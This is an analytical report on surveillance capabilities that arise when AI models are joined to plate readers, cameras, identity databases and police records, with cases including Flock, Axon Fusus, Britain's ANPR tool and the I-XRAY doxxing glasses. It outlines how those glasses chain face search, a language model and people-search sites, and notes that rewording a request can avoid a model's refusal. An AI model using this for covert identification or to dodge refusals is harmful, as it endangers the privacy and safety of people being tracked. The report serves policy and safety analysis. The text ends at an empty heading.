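# Capabilities that arise when AI models are connected to cameras, databases and records

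## Models, systems and the infrastructure they are connected to

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a list of the vehicles in it, or a question into a paragraph of text. A model alone has no camera, file of car owners or record of who passed a street corner last week. Police forces, city governments and companies supply these when they connect models to camera networks, license plate databases, police files and commercial data about households. A connected system consists of the model and the sensors, databases, software, permissions and staff it works with. It may be able to find, identify or follow a person when the model alone could not.

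Government testers have begun to treat models and systems as different things. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, guidance that Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) issued in July 2026, describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it. That product may include software that fetches documents for the model to draw on, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools that let the model act on other programs. The guidance follows one familiar fault, hallucination (the fluent invention of false content), through several products. A general-purpose model invents a historical fact. The same model could invent a refund policy inside a customer-service chatbot, and in a system with access to payments it might go on to process the wrong refund.

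Xia and Zhu (2024) had made a similar point about cars in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*: testing the model that recognizes objects during parking cannot establish that the car is safe, because the car must also maneuver and avoid obstacles. They add that guardrails, access to tools and user behavior all affect what a general-purpose system can do, compared with its model alone.

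Large installations often contain several models. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a data platform that Palantir sells to militaries. It gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Some of its models find vehicles and structures in images, others extract people and places from text, and a query interface accepts questions in plain English. The paper concludes that people should name the particular system they mean instead of arguing about "AI". This advice also suits police technology, because one product name can cover a camera, several models and someone else's database.

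Integration here means both connecting a model to existing sensors and data and the resulting connections. The integrator is the company or agency that connects them. The operator, which European law calls the deployer, is the organization that uses the finished system, such as a police force. Someone other than the integrator or operator may have trained the model.

### One query, from the camera to the patrol car

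Suppose a police analyst searches on Thursday for "red pickup near the school on Tuesday evening". The system did most of the work behind the answer on Tuesday, before anyone had a question about the pickup.

It began when the truck passed a plate reader, a camera that reads vehicle license plates and stores each with a time and place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, these cameras automatically photograph or film passing vehicles, and an algorithm reads the plates. The Congressional Research Service also cites a crowdsourced map that showed more than 137,000 of these cameras in the United States at the end of August 2026, over 80% of them attributed to one company, Flock Safety. An ordinary security camera at the school gate, without plate-reading software, may also have filmed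 the truck.

Software then turns the picture into data. *Efficient License Plate Recognition in Videos Using Visual Rhythm* (2025) describes YOLO, a widely used detector that draws a box around each object and assigns it a class in a single pass through a neural network. Optical character recognition converts the pixels inside the plate's box into text, and other software labels the vehicle's color and body type. In *Axon Fusus & Lightpost*, a talk at Stanford, Moore (2026) described a palm-sized device that runs such analysis on existing cameras, so that police without a plate number can search by a car's make and model or by the color of a shirt.

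Vision-language models, which accept images and text together, are another option, because an operator can change what they look for by changing a sentence. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) took one frame per second from a public collection of crime footage and asked four such models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed fighting. A "yes" sent the frame to a human reviewer, and an unclear answer raised no alert. The most reliable model flagged possibly relevant activity in more than 66% of the videos and cut reviewing time by more than 85%. Because each model received only one frame at a time, the method is weak at detecting events that can be recognized only from a sequence of frames.

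The software stores each detection in an index as a row with the plate text, color, body type, camera and time. The row often includes a string of numbers that represents the image's appearance and lets software compare it with a typed description. The software searches these rows instead of the footage, so an answer can come back in seconds. It first has to convert the analyst's sentence into something a database can use. "Near the school" becomes a set of cameras within some distance of some school, and "Tuesday evening" becomes a start and end time. If the software sets the start of evening at 6:00, the search misses a truck that passed at 5:50.

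Commercial products already accept such sentences. *How Assist AI in VehicleManager is Evolving Vehicle Search* (Tice, 2025) gives "red sedan with a bumper sticker" as an example for Motorola Solutions' product. When a standard search finds nothing, the product also offers vehicles with closely related attributes, so a search for the red pickup might return an orange one. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises a search across both video feeds and plate readers, including cameras that other agencies, businesses or neighbors have agreed to share. On the same page, a police operator in Elk Grove recalls looking through 6,000 hits for one car, compared with three using the new search. This is a testimonial chosen by the vendor, not a measurement, but it shows that the index is meant to reduce the number of results an operator has to check. How far back a search can go depends on how long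 the system's operator keeps the rows. Flock announced on August 13, 2026 that it was cutting its default retention period to seven days, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. Under that default, an analyst who waited ten days to ask about Tuesday would find nothing.

Software can also search without a user's query, by comparing each new sighting with a watchlist of faces or plates and sending an alert when one matches. The Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* describes the plate version, which police call a hot list. Many agencies take theirs from the FBI's National Crime Information Center. The digital rights group EFF used documents from 13 agencies to determine which of them had enabled the center's list of immigration violators. Agencies turn that list on or off with a checkbox in the settings, so a passing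 car could set off an immigration alert in one town but not in another with identical cameras and models.

To get from the analyst's pictures of trucks to a person, the system must match sightings to each other and then to an identity. A clear plate makes the first step easy. If the plate is missing, software can follow the vehicle by its appearance and movement. *LAVA* (Yu, 2025) describes a program that takes a plain-language request, finds the stretches of traffic video likely to show the target, detects the target in them and joins its appearances into a continuous track. For the second step, the state's registration file gives the owner of a plate, who may not have been driving.

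Commercial identity databases contain more than the registration file. Companies compile names, addresses, phone numbers and family ties from many sources and sell access to them. Motorola Solutions describes how a control room can look up the names, ages and phone numbers of a household while deputies are at the house because a neighbor reported screaming. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* reported, from leaked slides, chats and meeting audio, that Flock was developing a product to "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person" using data brokers, people-lookup services and breached data.

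A language model can take over the work of moving between all these sources. Engineers give it tools, which are programs it calls by writing a structured request. Software runs the request and returns the records as text, which the model uses to write its next request. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a realistic simulation of such a system for Allentown, Pennsylvania, with about 125,000 invented residents and fifteen separate sources, including the transportation department, banks, phone carriers and a plate-reader company. The sources don't share a common ID number for each person, so a model has to carry identifiers from one source to another. For example, it takes a plate from the camera company, looks up the owner's Social Security number in the registration file, and uses that number to search bank records. Every request must state a reason for the audit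 log. Broad camera searches can cover at most 24 hours, while a search for one known plate can cover up to 31 days.

Under those rules, a search for the red pickup on Tuesday evening would fit inside the 24-hour limit. It would yield a license plate, and searching for that plate would reveal a month of the truck's movements, extending the inquiry beyond Tuesday and the school. Existing products differ in how many of these steps a model carries out. Axon, a police equipment company, sells an assistant with access to an agency's own data, according to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026), and Flock's OS Investigate adds automatically generated leads.

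The last link in the chain is a person, often an analyst in a real-time crime center, a police hub whose software brings camera feeds, plate reads, emergency calls and records into one view. More than 300 US police departments have one, according to a trade association count reported by Police1. CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers* (2025) defines the centers by this integration of sources. According to CJTTEC, their analysts differ from ordinary crime analysts because they support patrol officers while a call is still live. The analyst's decision is part of the connected system's outcome, whether the analyst notices that the truck in the picture is orange and drops the matter or sends a patrol car to the owner's address.

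### How a model evaluation works

A model evaluation tests a model on fixed tasks or prompts, outside the setting where people will use it. The evaluator chooses an ability to measure, writes tasks that require it, decides what counts as a correct answer and scores the outputs. A benchmark is a set of tasks used to test many models. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of whether a model can do something from tests of its effect on people and events. The latter include uplift studies, which compare how well people complete a task with and without the model. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get past a model's safeguards.

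Results on KierstonBench, the test that Semenov and Dorofeev built on their simulated city, depend heavily on the scoring. They gave sixteen language models the same agent software, the same records and twenty minutes for each of 32 tasks. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a model that declined to answer got zero. A ranked list of suspects earned the credit for its best correct name, divided by that name's rank. The credits for the wrong names, each divided by its rank, were then subtracted, up to a total of 1. A list with a fully identified innocent person first and the fully identified culprit second therefore scored 1/2 − 1 = −0.5. The same list might count as a success for a system built to generate leads.

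On KierstonBench, all sixteen models recovered the true license plate from several conflicting machine readings. None found the perpetrator in any of the five tasks that asked for one, and the best model averaged 0.55 across all tasks. The benchmark includes tools and linked records, but it is still a model evaluation because the city is simulated, no analyst reviews the answers, and only the model changes between runs. A system evaluation would test a whole connected system with its own data, tools and users.

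Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or training. A model that fails when asked once in plain terms may succeed with better instructions, mapping software, ten attempts, or extra training on similar cases. A low score after little elicitation is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Semenov and Dorofeev ran each task once per model because of cost, and they warn that a second attempt could change small differences between models.

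Developers and governments use test results to rank models, to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards and, most consequentially, to claim that a model does or does not have a dangerous ability. CSET urges restraint because the tests measure proxies for a risk, and a model that does well on a task may not do well in the field. Singapore AISI likewise warns that a model with a strong benchmark score may fail once developers combine it with specialized data, filters and longer workflows. Both warnings concern models that do worse in use than in testing. A separate problem is that a system may be able to do more than the test of its model suggested, and a favorable safety result offers less protection against this.

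### Capability, inclination and use

A capability is what a model or system can reliably do when someone directs it to. An inclination is what a model tends to do when asked, including whether it refuses. In one KierstonBench task, models were asked to name the people taking part in an ongoing protest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused before making any queries, citing the sensitivity of political participation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered and scored 0.36, the highest of the sixteen models. Astra's score of zero does not show that it was incapable of the task. On the shooting tasks, it searched phone, plate and payment records before declining to name anyone. An integrator faced with the refusal could switch to another model and keep the same cameras and databases.

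Evidence of how operators actually use a system comes more from search logs and court files than from test scores. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches in which police had used Flock's cameras to look for people. The searches used descriptions such as "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Logs do not, however, cover searches that a system could perform but nobody has tried yet.

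Testing the parts of an installation separately does not show everything the whole installation can do. In the case of the red pickup, a test of the detector would measure the share of vehicles it finds, and a test of the plate reader would measure how often it misreads plates. A benchmark for the language model would measure how well it chains queries over the records the evaluator supplied. None of these results would show that the analyst could find the truck's owner, home address and last month of movements by the end of the afternoon.

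## What it means for a capability to belong to a connected system

To say that a police system can identify drivers is to say what would happen if somebody set it to that task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyze such claims about models, drawing on an older philosophical debate about human abilities. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried.

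"Reliably" rules out luck. A program that picks words at random will, very rarely, answer an exam question correctly, but that doesn't mean it can pass the exam. "Tried" is harder to apply, because a model may have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add when adding best explains its output, and they propose a test. The answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the tester only rewords the question. A model instructed to print 57 in response to every question will get this sum right but fail the test.

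They also allow for failure under bad conditions. A clumsy prompt doesn't remove an ability from a model, just as a dark room doesn't remove an expert's ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries. So a model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Those conditions include the prompt, the settings for choosing each next word and most of the software around the model.

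For a connected system, "some set of conditions" is too broad. If databases counted as background conditions, almost any current language model would count as able to name the owner of the red pickup, even in a town that had never bought a camera, because some registration file exists that would let it do so. Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations is best treated as part of the thing under evaluation. In a town's installation, the cameras, files, access rights and analysts therefore belong to the system, because they stay the same from one search to the next while the wording of the search varies.

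A restriction on what a system may do removes a capability only if the system itself enforces it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the system made up of model and filter lacks it. Similarly, if the software rejects every broad camera search longer than 24 hours, the system can't run a month-long one, whichever model it contains. A rule in the staff handbook against month-long searches leaves the capability in place, because an analyst who ignored the rule would succeed.

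When a system includes people, "trying" is easier to understand, because the staff set out to do the task. Changing the question is still a useful test. Suppose a system answers "who was driving?" by returning the truck's registered owner. It may be right on most trips, but a tester who included borrowed trucks would find that the answer stayed the same when the driver changed, which would show that the system can identify a truck's owner but not its driver.

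In the rest of this report, a connected system has a capability if its staff, when they tried to do the task, would succeed within a stated time in at least a stated share of cases, using the model, data and permissions they actually have. The capability *arises from integration* if the same staff would fall short of that share, in the same time, with either connected part alone. The two parts may be a model and a database, or two databases.

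### Faster, affordable or newly possible

Integration often just makes an existing task faster. The video screening that Cavasin and colleagues tested is an example if the reviewers would otherwise have watched all the footage themselves. They save most of an afternoon but learn nothing they wouldn't have learned anyway. Under the definition, no capability arises from integration here, because they could already do the task.

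In other cases, staff could in principle do the task, but it cost too much. An analyst could find every appearance of one truck in a month of a city's footage by watching all of it, but no police force would pay for that. Once software has indexed the footage, the search is affordable. Whether the software only speeds up a task or makes it practical for the first time depends on the budget and the deadline. In a fraud case, naming a driver in an hour instead of a day is a convenience, but if the truck is carrying a kidnapped child, a name that takes a day to find may be useless.

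Integration can also make possible a task that no component could do alone, however long the staff worked. Plate reads show where and when a plate was seen, and a registration file shows who owns the vehicle. Staff would need both to learn whose truck passed a school on Tuesday, and they could find out immediately by matching the plate number.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether staff with only one component and unlimited time could eventually do the task. If they could, integration has made the task faster or cheaper; otherwise, it has made the task possible. In police work, new possibilities seem to come mostly from joining sources of data, since a patient person could do much of what the models do. The models matter mainly because paying people to do that work would be expensive.

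People often call these capabilities "emergent", but in research on language models the word usually refers to abilities that appear as models grow or as training continues. For example, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on reasoning that appears during reinforcement learning, separates tasks that a model has effectively no chance of solving from tasks that it solves with at least some minimum probability. That threshold, which excludes lucky guesses, is useful for connected systems too. But the paper studies a change inside the model, whereas connecting a model to other systems can leave its weights unchanged.

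An emergent capability can also be intended and predictable. Vendors build natural-language vehicle search on purpose, although Xia and Zhu pair "unintended" with "emergent" when they list what a system evaluation should look for. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, as saying that engineers can usually predict the emergent behavior of a system they designed, and notes that other safety researchers doubt this. Some philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, for wholes that nobody could explain even with full knowledge of the parts. That sense isn't needed here, because anyone who knows what is in the plate reads and the registration file can explain exactly why joining them produces a name.

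### Measuring the interaction

One number shows how much of a system's success depends on having both parts together. Let V be the share of cases in which the same staff succeed within the time limit. Measure it with the model and the data together, with each of them alone, and with neither. The interaction is then

I = V(model + data) − V(model) − V(data) + V(neither).

Take an invented example in which the task is to identify a driver within an hour.

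| What the staff have | Success within an hour |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| The model only | 2% |
| The data only | 10% |
| Both | 80% |

Here I = 80 − 2 − 10 + 0 = 68 percentage points. Adding the separate results gives an expected success rate of 12% for the combination, and I is the amount by which that forecast falls short of 80%. I is also the difference between the 70 points the model adds for staff with the data and the 2 points it adds for staff without it.

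The size of the interaction depends heavily on how much time the staff have. If the same staff had a week, those with only the data might reach 70% by working through the records by hand, while those with both the data and the model might reach 85%. If the model alone still yields 2%, the interaction falls to 13 points. A drop like this indicates that the model was saving labor. If the task had needed information that only the other component held, more time would not have helped staff who lacked that component.

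I also has to be read together with V. If the staff always fail with neither part or with only one, and succeed 5% of the time with both, I is a positive 5 points, but a system that succeeds so rarely does not have the capability by any sensible threshold. I can also be negative even when integration helps. Suppose two plate-reader networks cover mostly the same streets, and the staff succeed 0% of the time with neither, 60% with either one alone, and 75% with both. Having both is better than having one, but I is −45 points because the networks largely duplicate each other.

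### I-XRAY

In 2024, two Harvard students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, built a system small enough to check the definition against. *I-XRAY* describes glasses that reveal a stranger's name, home address, phone number and relatives to the wearer, made by integrating five established technologies. Laptop Mag's *Are my Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses spying on me?* lists the main steps in order. Meta's camera glasses streamed video to Instagram, and software captured faces from the stream. A face search engine such as PimEyes found web pages with matching photographs. A language model read those pages and extracted details such as the person's name and occupation. The name was then used to look up an address and phone number on FastPeopleSearch, a people-search site.

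None of these components could find a stranger's home address from a picture of their face on its own. The glasses supply only a picture, and the people-search site needs a name. The language model could read about a stranger only after another component had found the right page. Joining face search to people search made the task possible.

The language model automated steps that a person could do by hand. Someone with the photograph and accounts on both sites could read the search results, work out the name and type it in. Nguyen and Ardayfio say I-XRAY was unique because it ran entirely automatically, thanks to recent progress in language models. For someone with an evening to spare, the model mostly saves effort. But a person working by hand would probably fail within the length of a conversation on a train platform, so under that time limit the capability arises from connecting the model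 to the rest of the system.

Nobody has published the four success rates needed to measure this. A full comparison of the five technologies would cover 32 combinations, and the face search engine also contains a model, so an evaluator would first have to specify which model they meant. The evidence is a demonstration video and some reported trials. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses to Instantly Dox* reported that the students tested the glasses on unsuspecting people in some cases. This evidence shows that the combination can work, but not how often, so it doesn't establish whether the combination works reliably.

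I-XRAY's ability to identify a person depends partly on databases that others control. According to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, it could not identify the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox, who had opted out of PimEyes. The system lost this capability for Cox because his entry in that database had changed, while the glasses, code and language model stayed the same. The students accordingly published instructions for leaving such databases, though they later added that some people had trouble removing themselves from FastPeopleSearch.

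I-XRAY also depended on permissions. According to *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have 'irreversible consequences'*, PimEyes told Biometric Update that it had banned the students' accounts. A ban leaves the software intact but removes one of its sources, at least until the user opens another account or switches to a rival search engine. The definition therefore counts data and permissions as parts of the system. Treating them only as conditions for testing the model would hide what determined whether I-XRAY worked.

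### Safety as a property of the whole

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related, better-known argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property*. They contend that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline. The page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the model never receives that page. A model that refused to write any email of this sort would also have to refuse to write ordinary office emails.

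The language model in I-XRAY did equally ordinary work. It extracted names from web pages, which is the same task whether the user is compiling a bibliography or identifying a stranger on a train. A developer could train the model to refuse requests that mention a covert photograph, but an integrator can leave the photograph out of the request.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful regardless of what anyone does with them. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and that the skill lies in choosing the right level for each. The two essays are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not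 useless. Neither essay settles where a capability resides. A refusal built into the model may be a worthwhile obstacle even when the capability belongs to the system.

Their proposal to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow, applies directly to the invented example. Where staff already have the data, the model raises their success rate from 10% to 80%, so its marginal contribution is 70 percentage points. In a town without the data, it is 2 points. Two very different assessments of the same model would therefore both be correct.

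Safety engineers reached a similar view long before language models. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a property of the system, not of its components. Her later paper *Safety-III* (2026) gives the example that firing a gun away from oneself in an empty desert is safe, but firing it in a crowded mall is not, even though the gun works equally well in both places. She concludes that safety depends on context while reliability does not. Her claim about reliability fits a gun better than a license plate reader, which makes more mistakes when plates are dirty or badly lit.

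Leveson also told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen even though nothing failed, because of how the components interact. The same can happen in surveillance. A plate reader can read a plate correctly, a registration file can return the correct owner and a people-search site can give the correct address, and together they can lead a violent ex-husband to the house where his former wife is hiding.

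Leveson developed STAMP, a method for finding such dangers in advance. Analysts diagram the whole organization, including managers and regulators, as layers of control, then look for ways that control could break down. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends STAMP for AI but lists as an open question whether its usefulness in other industries will carry over. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies Leveson's view to the International AI Safety Report and objects that the report defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. I-XRAY's language model would look safe by that definition, since its output was a person's name.

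The argument about safety only partly supports the argument about capability. Safety depends on which losses people want to avoid, and the ex-husband and his former wife disagree about that. They would agree on whether the system can find her address, because that is a question of fact. The claim that capabilities belong to connected systems therefore needs its own defense, and two objections are worth answering.

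### Was the ability in the model all along?

One objection is that the databases only released a capability the model already had. Harding and Sharadin's filter example seems to support this, since the model behind the filter keeps its general ability. *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, by Koslicki, summarizes a closer parallel from the philosopher Barbara Vetter, who holds that a key and a door jointly have the potential for the key to open the door. The key also has its own potential, which depends on the joint one. Vetter also recognizes potentials to acquire further potentials, so someone who has never touched a violin may still have the potential to play it, if they could learn.

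In that extended sense, a language model with no data does have the potential to identify drivers. It can already read a record, pick out a name and write the next query, and an evaluator can test those skills before anyone connects the model to anything. But every competent general-purpose model has this potential, even in a town without cameras, so it doesn't explain why the police in one place can find the pickup's owner by the end of the afternoon and the police in another can't.

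The objection works equally well in reverse, since the model and the millions of stored plate reads each needed the other. "Finkish Dispositions" (Lewis, 1997) describes dispositions that come in pairs, where two things jointly produce a response when they meet. The interaction measure also treats the two parts the same way, so swapping "model" and "data" in the formula leaves I unchanged. If the capability belongs more to one part than the other, it probably belongs more to the data, because an integrator can replace the model, but no model can recover plate reads that the operator has deleted.

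Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have a disposition that depends on its surroundings. Park lists David Lewis among those who say no and Jennifer McKitrick among those who say yes. The definition doesn't depend on who is right. Deleting the database stops the search whether the model has a potential that depends on the database or only the two together have that potential.

### Does every tool have emergent capabilities?

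By this definition, a key and a lock have a joint capability, and so do a telephone and a phone book. That is correct and isn't a problem, because the definition identifies only where a capability resides. A joint capability need not be surprising, dangerous or unique to AI. Some connections create no joint capability. For example, linking a speech transcriber to cameras without microphones gives the staff nothing they didn't have before, so I is zero.

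A high I alone doesn't mean that a combination deserves attention. A computer and an electrical outlet have an interaction of 100 percentage points on almost any computing task, but nobody worries about this because everyone who tests, sells or regulates computers assumes that the buyer has electricity. The developer of a language model doesn't assume that the buyer has a county's plate reads, and the council that approved the plate readers may have voted years before such a model existed. Each may have judged its own part assuming it would stay separate, so tests of the model may miss the capability.

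Plate reads also have a wider reach than a key, which opens one door, known to whoever cut it. They cover everyone who drove past a camera, and an analyst can decide afterwards whom to look for.

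## Police and state systems already in use

Once license plate reads are searchable, an analyst can look up where a particular driver's car has been. Some newer software also suggests which drivers to look up, and police in the United States, Britain and China have tried some form of it.

The evidence about these systems is uneven. A vendor's web page shows what the company offers, and exposed code shows what its engineers built or planned to build, but neither shows that the product works. Search logs record what officers did with a system, but rarely whether its answers were correct.

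### Flock's OS Investigate

In August 2026, WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron described an AI tool that Flock Safety was testing with a small group of US police agencies. Flock first called it Nightshift and now calls it OS Investigate. According to The Next Web, it can connect Flock's vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, 911 dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Kresak (2026) reported in *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* that the code listed 45 functions available to the tool.

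Officers using Flock's AI tool type requests in plain language or start from one of 69 prewritten prompts, which they can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 are for finding patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behavior, and the tool returns vehicles or people that match. One prompt is for finding likely witnesses by identifying the cars that cameras in a neighborhood recorded most often in the previous two weeks. Another is for finding cars that stopped at three or more shops within three days. A third is for identifying people with more than two arrests in two years, mapping their homes and producing a detailed "workup" on three of them. The tool filters out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business vans, which leaves mostly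 private cars.

In the witness search, combining plate reads with an identity database lets an officer start with a neighborhood and a two-week period and end with names, home addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. The search needs both sources because the plate reads narrow it to certain cars and the database identifies people connected to them. The language model probably matters less here than the data, since a programmer with the same access could write a query for cars that visited three shops in three days. The model lets an officer who can't program run the same search and revise it, for example by changing "three shops" to "two".

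Flock had already advertised some of these abilities separately. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes the company's marketing for alerts about suspect vehicles detected in several states, a "Convoy Search" for vehicles often seen together, and a search for vehicles seen in multiple locations. In August 2025 Flock announced a product that finds relevant records and images in response to plain-language requests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). OS Investigate adds the police files and identity data. It also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often their cars and the driver's appear together at the same camera, which would include strangers with the same commute.

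For years Flock told the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." This claim fails for a connected system that passes the plate to an identity database. It might be defensible for a plate reader alone, since the camera has no record of who owns the car, but even that is doubtful because some of the searches are for people on foot. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* cites WIRED's finding that officers could search an area drawn on a map for people matching a physical description. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* points out that Flock advertises searches such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat." If such a search returns the same man at four cameras, the officer has tracked him without learning his name.

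Flock told WIRED that OS Investigate is still in development, its features may change before any wider release, and it is separate from the plate readers. The company did not dispute the features WIRED described. It presented the tool as a way for investigators to work across information that their agencies can already access. That may well be true of each source, but the concern is what officers can learn by searching the sources together.

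The case against the tool is also incomplete. Mehrotra, Cameron and a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi worked from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They rebuilt a mock-up of the interface but never had access to the live tool. The files contained the prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but did not include the model's underlying instructions or the checks that Flock's servers apply. For example, the form has a field for the officer's reason for each search and appears to accept any text, but the server could still reject the request. The code is good evidence of what Flock designed the tool to do, but the press accounts include no live search in which OS Investigate named someone, so its success rate is unknown.

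In September 2026, *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that a group of hackers had extracted the software from one of Flock's cameras. The same month, TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* covered a report that Flock's search systems include an "AI-powered watch list."

Critics and police disagree mostly about where suspicion should come from. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the tool goes beyond investigating suspicious people and decides who is suspicious. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, worries that an officer who orders the tool to find criminal patterns may get a different answer from one who asks whether there are any. A serving officer who spoke to WIRED anonymously was "slightly uncomfortable" with the witness search but thought police should use every tool available.

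### Axon Fusus and the real-time crime center

While OS Investigate was still in testing, hundreds of US police departments already had real-time crime centers, and many were adding AI software to them. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) calls Axon's Fusus a leader in such software. Fusus combines footage and data from body cameras, police dashcams, 911 dispatch, gunshot detectors and surveillance cameras, including those of private businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used it in 2024, the year Axon bought its maker. Axon says the number has more than doubled since.

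Axon openly advertises Fusus as a crime center that a department can set up quickly in the cloud, and police talk about it willingly. Benjamin Weir, a captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that a department could put analysts in a room with access to 40 different systems, but that this would slow them down. Quincy Whitner, a lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, said that Fusus combined city surveillance footage with license plate data to help his department find a man who had shot a police officer and fled. Officers elsewhere credit the centers with finding missing children, monitoring large events and checking dangerous scenes before anyone goes in.

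These are anecdotes from satisfied customers. The Greenville case shows that the combination worked at least once, but not how long the same analysts would have needed with separate logins. Weir explicitly describes a gain in speed, since staff could do the same work across 40 systems, but more slowly. During a manhunt, though, that delay could mean the police finish the work too late for it to help.

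Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told NPR that the debate about Flock puzzled him, because crime centers combine plate readers with video analytics and drones and let police look back through recent activity in a city. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 after intense backlash and is now contracting with Axon, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The switch is a real change for residents who objected to Flock's conduct as a company, but it may not be for those who objected to police having a searchable record of everyone's driving, since Axon connects its own plate-reading cameras to its real-time platform.

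Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues more generally that police used to need a stakeout or a tail to follow someone, so staff hours limited how many people they could watch. Software removes much of that limit without any legislature deciding that it should. Police told NPR that the prospect of stopping and solving crimes outweighs the risk of misuse. Michelle Iezzi, a deputy director in the Montgomery County police in Maryland, said that the police look only at people who are committing crimes. That describes whom they intend to search for, but the cameras record everybody, and analysts often search the footage because they don't yet know who committed the crime.

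Axon did not respond to NPR's requests for comment. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that the company values privacy and that such tools should amplify human ability without replacing human judgment.

### Britain's plate-reader analytics tool

British police have more than 12,000 fixed plate readers and nearly 1,900 mobile ones, which together record over 100 million vehicle locations a day. Until recently police used the network mainly to raise an alert when a wanted vehicle passed a camera, or to check whether a known car had been near a crime. In *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*, Wilding and Hymas used police documents to reveal a trial of an app that doesn't need an officer to specify a car first. It uses machine learning to pick out vehicles whose journeys look like "county lines" activity, in which gangs move drugs around the country by road.

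The Cabinet Office's contract notice *NPCC ANPR Analytics Tool* (2026) describes a tool that analyses records from the national plate-reading system. (ANPR, short for automatic number plate recognition, is the British term for plate reading.) Users export the records as ordinary table files and upload them to the tool, which identifies vehicles of interest and unusual patterns. Analysts then write intelligence packs that alert local police to opportunities for a stop and search.

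Chris Todd, the chief constable who chairs the police chiefs' data and analytics board, said that the tool "is not integrated to the national ANPR service" and works with a very small subset of its data. He is right that there is no live link, but an analyst who exports a file from one system and uploads it to another has still connected the two. The model can then find patterns across those records just as it could with a live link. The manual step limits speed and scale. On this description, the tool can search only the journeys that somebody has exported, not every journey in the country.

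Even a small subset of the records can be large. One percent of a single day's records is a million vehicle locations, and the police chiefs' data protection assessment says the project might collect millions of vehicle registrations.

A regional organized crime unit in the North West of England first tried the tool in 2022. In 2024 police extended the trial to the South East and to Yorkshire and Humber. The contract notice attributes this expansion to "significant increases" in the success rate of stops and searches related to county lines. It gives no figures and doesn't describe a comparison group, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the machine learning and how much from having analysts prepare packs for local officers. The current contract, worth £527,497.50, pays the AI company Faculty to develop the tool between July and December 2026, partly to produce the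 evidence for a decision on national adoption.

Campaigners object less to the tool's use in drug cases than to its possible later uses. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, notes that Britain introduced plate readers to counter terrorism and now uses them to enforce driving rules. Both Todd and the contract notice say that police may extend the tool to other types of crime. This would use the same cameras and records and mainly change the pattern the model detects.

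The Home Office says the trial is small and has strong security and data protection measures, and Todd adds that an ethics panel oversees it. *National ANPR Service*, a government assessment of the underlying database, acknowledges that the service could support systematic monitoring and tracking of individuals. It concludes that the police have mitigated the high risks well enough that they do not need to consult the data protection regulator first.

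### China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

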